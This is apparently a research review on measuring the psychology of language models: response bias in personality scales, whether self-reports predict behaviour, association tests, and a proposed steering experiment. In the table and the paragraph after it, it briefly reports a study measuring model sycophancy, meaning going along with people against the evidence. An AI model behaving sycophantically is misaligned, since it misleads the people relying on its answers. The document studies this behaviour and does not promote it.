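In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) show that tests designed for people can go badly wrong when used on language models. They gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, and compared the models' answers with those of large groups of people.

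Many personality scales contain reversed items. Someone who is neurotic should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who simply tends to pick high numbers will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues describe respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer apart while the bias moves them together.

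A model with no leaning either way on neuroticism ($\theta = 3$ on a scale from 1 to 5) and a bias of +1 would answer 4 to both ordinary and reversed items. It would look anxious on the ordinary items alone, with a score of 4, and calm on the reversed items alone, with a score of 2 after the usual conversion. Averaging the two scores gives the correct 3.

Average answers to ordinary and reversed neuroticism items correlated at −0.82 across people, as they should if the answers reflect a trait, but at +0.68 across models. The share of variation due to bias is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is this correlation, which is 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across five personality traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Five models answered every question with the same number.

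A large bias share could also arise if all models had the same strong character, since traits would then hardly vary between them. But the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale, where a model with no consistent trait would also fall.

The bias also made poor tests look reliable. The models' internal consistency was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but around zero or below on balanced scales. Psychologists would normally take the higher values as evidence of a coherent trait. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the agreement among items was −0.95. Behavioural tasks were no better than questionnaires, since a model that tends to choose the option labelled "B" will appear risk-seeking whenever "B" is the risky choice.

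The commercial models, tested in April and May 2026, were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person. Newer models may do better. The test items may also suit models badly (one is "I like to go to parties"), and a test designed for models might find stable traits.

Priming and association tests compare two conditions, which partly protects them from the effects of a model's general habits. A model that tends to write "Julia", or that always reasons at length, does so in both conditions, so the effect mostly cancels out. It does not cancel out if the habit depends on the condition, as when a model deliberates only if an instruction repeats a stereotype. Repeating the test cannot reveal this problem, because a habit and an association can both produce consistent results.

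### Does the score predict what the model does later?

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested when a model's descriptions of itself predict its behaviour. They compared broad personality questions with questions about a specific action, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game. Eleven models answered the questions and did four tasks, either in the same conversation or in separate ones. Each model ran under 27 combinations of settings, such as temperature (how random its choice of tokens is) and system prompt, with two versions of the questions, giving 54 observations per model. The individuals compared are therefore configurations of one model.

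The personality questions predicted almost nothing. The table shows the results for the specific questions. The last column is the correlation between a model's behaviour just after the questions and its behaviour in a fresh conversation.

| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
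| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Association test | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy (going along with others against the evidence), the questions predicted behaviour only while they were still in the conversation. The models described themselves fairly consistently in both settings (0.59), but their behaviour changed completely. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the behaviour. Priming could also explain the link that Bai and colleagues found between association scores and decisions, because GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt. To show that a measure predicts behaviour, researchers need to test the two in separate conversations.

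Behaviour on the association test was very stable, which is a good sign for indirect measures. The negative correlations are odder, because models that declared a stronger intention to sort words without bias then gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, by analogy with people who try to suppress a bias. But a theory is hard to refute if a positive correlation confirms it on three tasks and a negative one confirms it on the fourth, and it isn't clear that models suppress biases as people do. The average also hides large differences between models. Over all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a reliably positive link between what they said and how they behaved in separate conversations.

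*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, by Sandro Andric, tested an indirect measure against behaviour. Twenty-four models sorted 32 words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". They then chose between a selfish and an unselfish option in 17 situations, for instance whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The association score from the sorting task correlated only weakly with the share of unselfish choices (0.22, 95 percent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57).

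That interval includes both zero and a fairly strong correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the reliabilities matched the earlier example, the expected observed correlation would be 0.32. With 24 models, the chance of detecting a correlation of that size is only about one in three. Raising it to four in five would take about 75 models. A pilot with eight models had produced a correlation of −0.63, which shows how far off estimates from such small samples can be.

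The association scores also had little room to vary. They averaged 0.87 out of 1, and 42 percent of the models scored above 0.9. High scores are not surprising, since a model only has to know what "selfish" means to put it under "self-interest". Andric acknowledges that the test is closer to a test of word meanings than to the human IAT. The models' own ratings of their altruism did not clearly predict their choices either (0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66), so the study cannot show whether asking models directly predicts their choices better or worse than measuring indirectly.

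Test scores seem to track behaviour better when the test resembles the behaviour. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes an adapted IAT that measured the sentiment models attach to neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. Both the test and the writing involve sentiment, so they are much more alike than knowing what "greedy" means and advising a friend to give money away.

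### Setting the strength of a concept

All this evidence is correlational, and with models researchers can do better. One experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose 40 concepts, such as bread, and give each an unrelated partner whose name is about as common, such as violin.
2. Add the internal vector for a concept to the model's own vectors at five strengths, from zero to just below the point where the model stops writing sensibly.
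3. At each strength, measure facilitation in bits, settling depth, reasoning length and an association score, for both the concept and its partner, in ten different wordings.
4. In a separate conversation at the same strength, record behaviour that the concept should influence, such as how often bread turns up in a story or survives in a ten-word summary.

A valid measure should change steadily with the strength of the concept and stay flat for its partner. Suppose the concept is bread and its partner is violin. If facilitation for bread rises from 0 to 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 bits over the five levels of strength, while facilitation for violin stays near 0.1, the measure has followed the concept. If reasoning gets longer by the same amount on questions about bread and about violins, the increase reflects a general disturbance of the model.

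Comparing scores across wordings gives the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in strength. If differences in strength produce a variance of 4, and wording and noise together produce a variance of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Reliability would be far lower for a measure that follows the concept in only one wording.

Testing whether the measure predicts behaviour needs more care. Both would rise with the strength that the researchers set, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated in an unaltered model. Researchers should therefore test prediction at strength zero, where they have added nothing. If the measure is useful, concepts that score higher in the unaltered model should also appear more often in its stories and summaries.

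Adding the vector for bread may also raise the probability of the word "bread" directly, in which case surprisal would pass the test almost automatically. To guard against this, researchers could also set the strength by training copies of the model on different numbers of texts about bread, say 0, 3, 10 and 30, and see whether each measure follows the number of texts as well as it follows the vector.

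Parts of this design already exist. When Martorell and Bianchi shifted a model's internal state, its ratings of itself usually moved as expected, which meets the first requirement. The changes were mostly not specific to that state, however, as the second requires. Zhou and colleagues' edits to a signal inside Llama 2 come close to a graded test for structural priming. Lederman and Mahowald's question about having hands served as the unrelated partner.

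*RPAM* (2026) checks a new measure of association against a different standard, people's ratings of how related two words are. The measure's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.57 in GPT-2, 0.65 in Mistral and 0.78 in the instruct version of Mistral. This is useful convergent evidence, but if a measure correctly detected an association that a model has and people lack, that would lower its correlation with the ratings. Checking against strengths set by the researchers avoids this problem, and checking against the contents of the J-space might too, if the lens reads them accurately.

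The same experiment could separate accessibility from salience. Researchers would hold bread at a fixed strength and raise violin from zero to the same level. Salience is priority over competitors, so a measure of it should fall for bread as violin gets stronger, while a measure of accessibility should hardly change. A stronger competitor can also raise the surprisal of "bread", so a better measure of accessibility here is how much more probable "bread" is than a neutral word such as "table".
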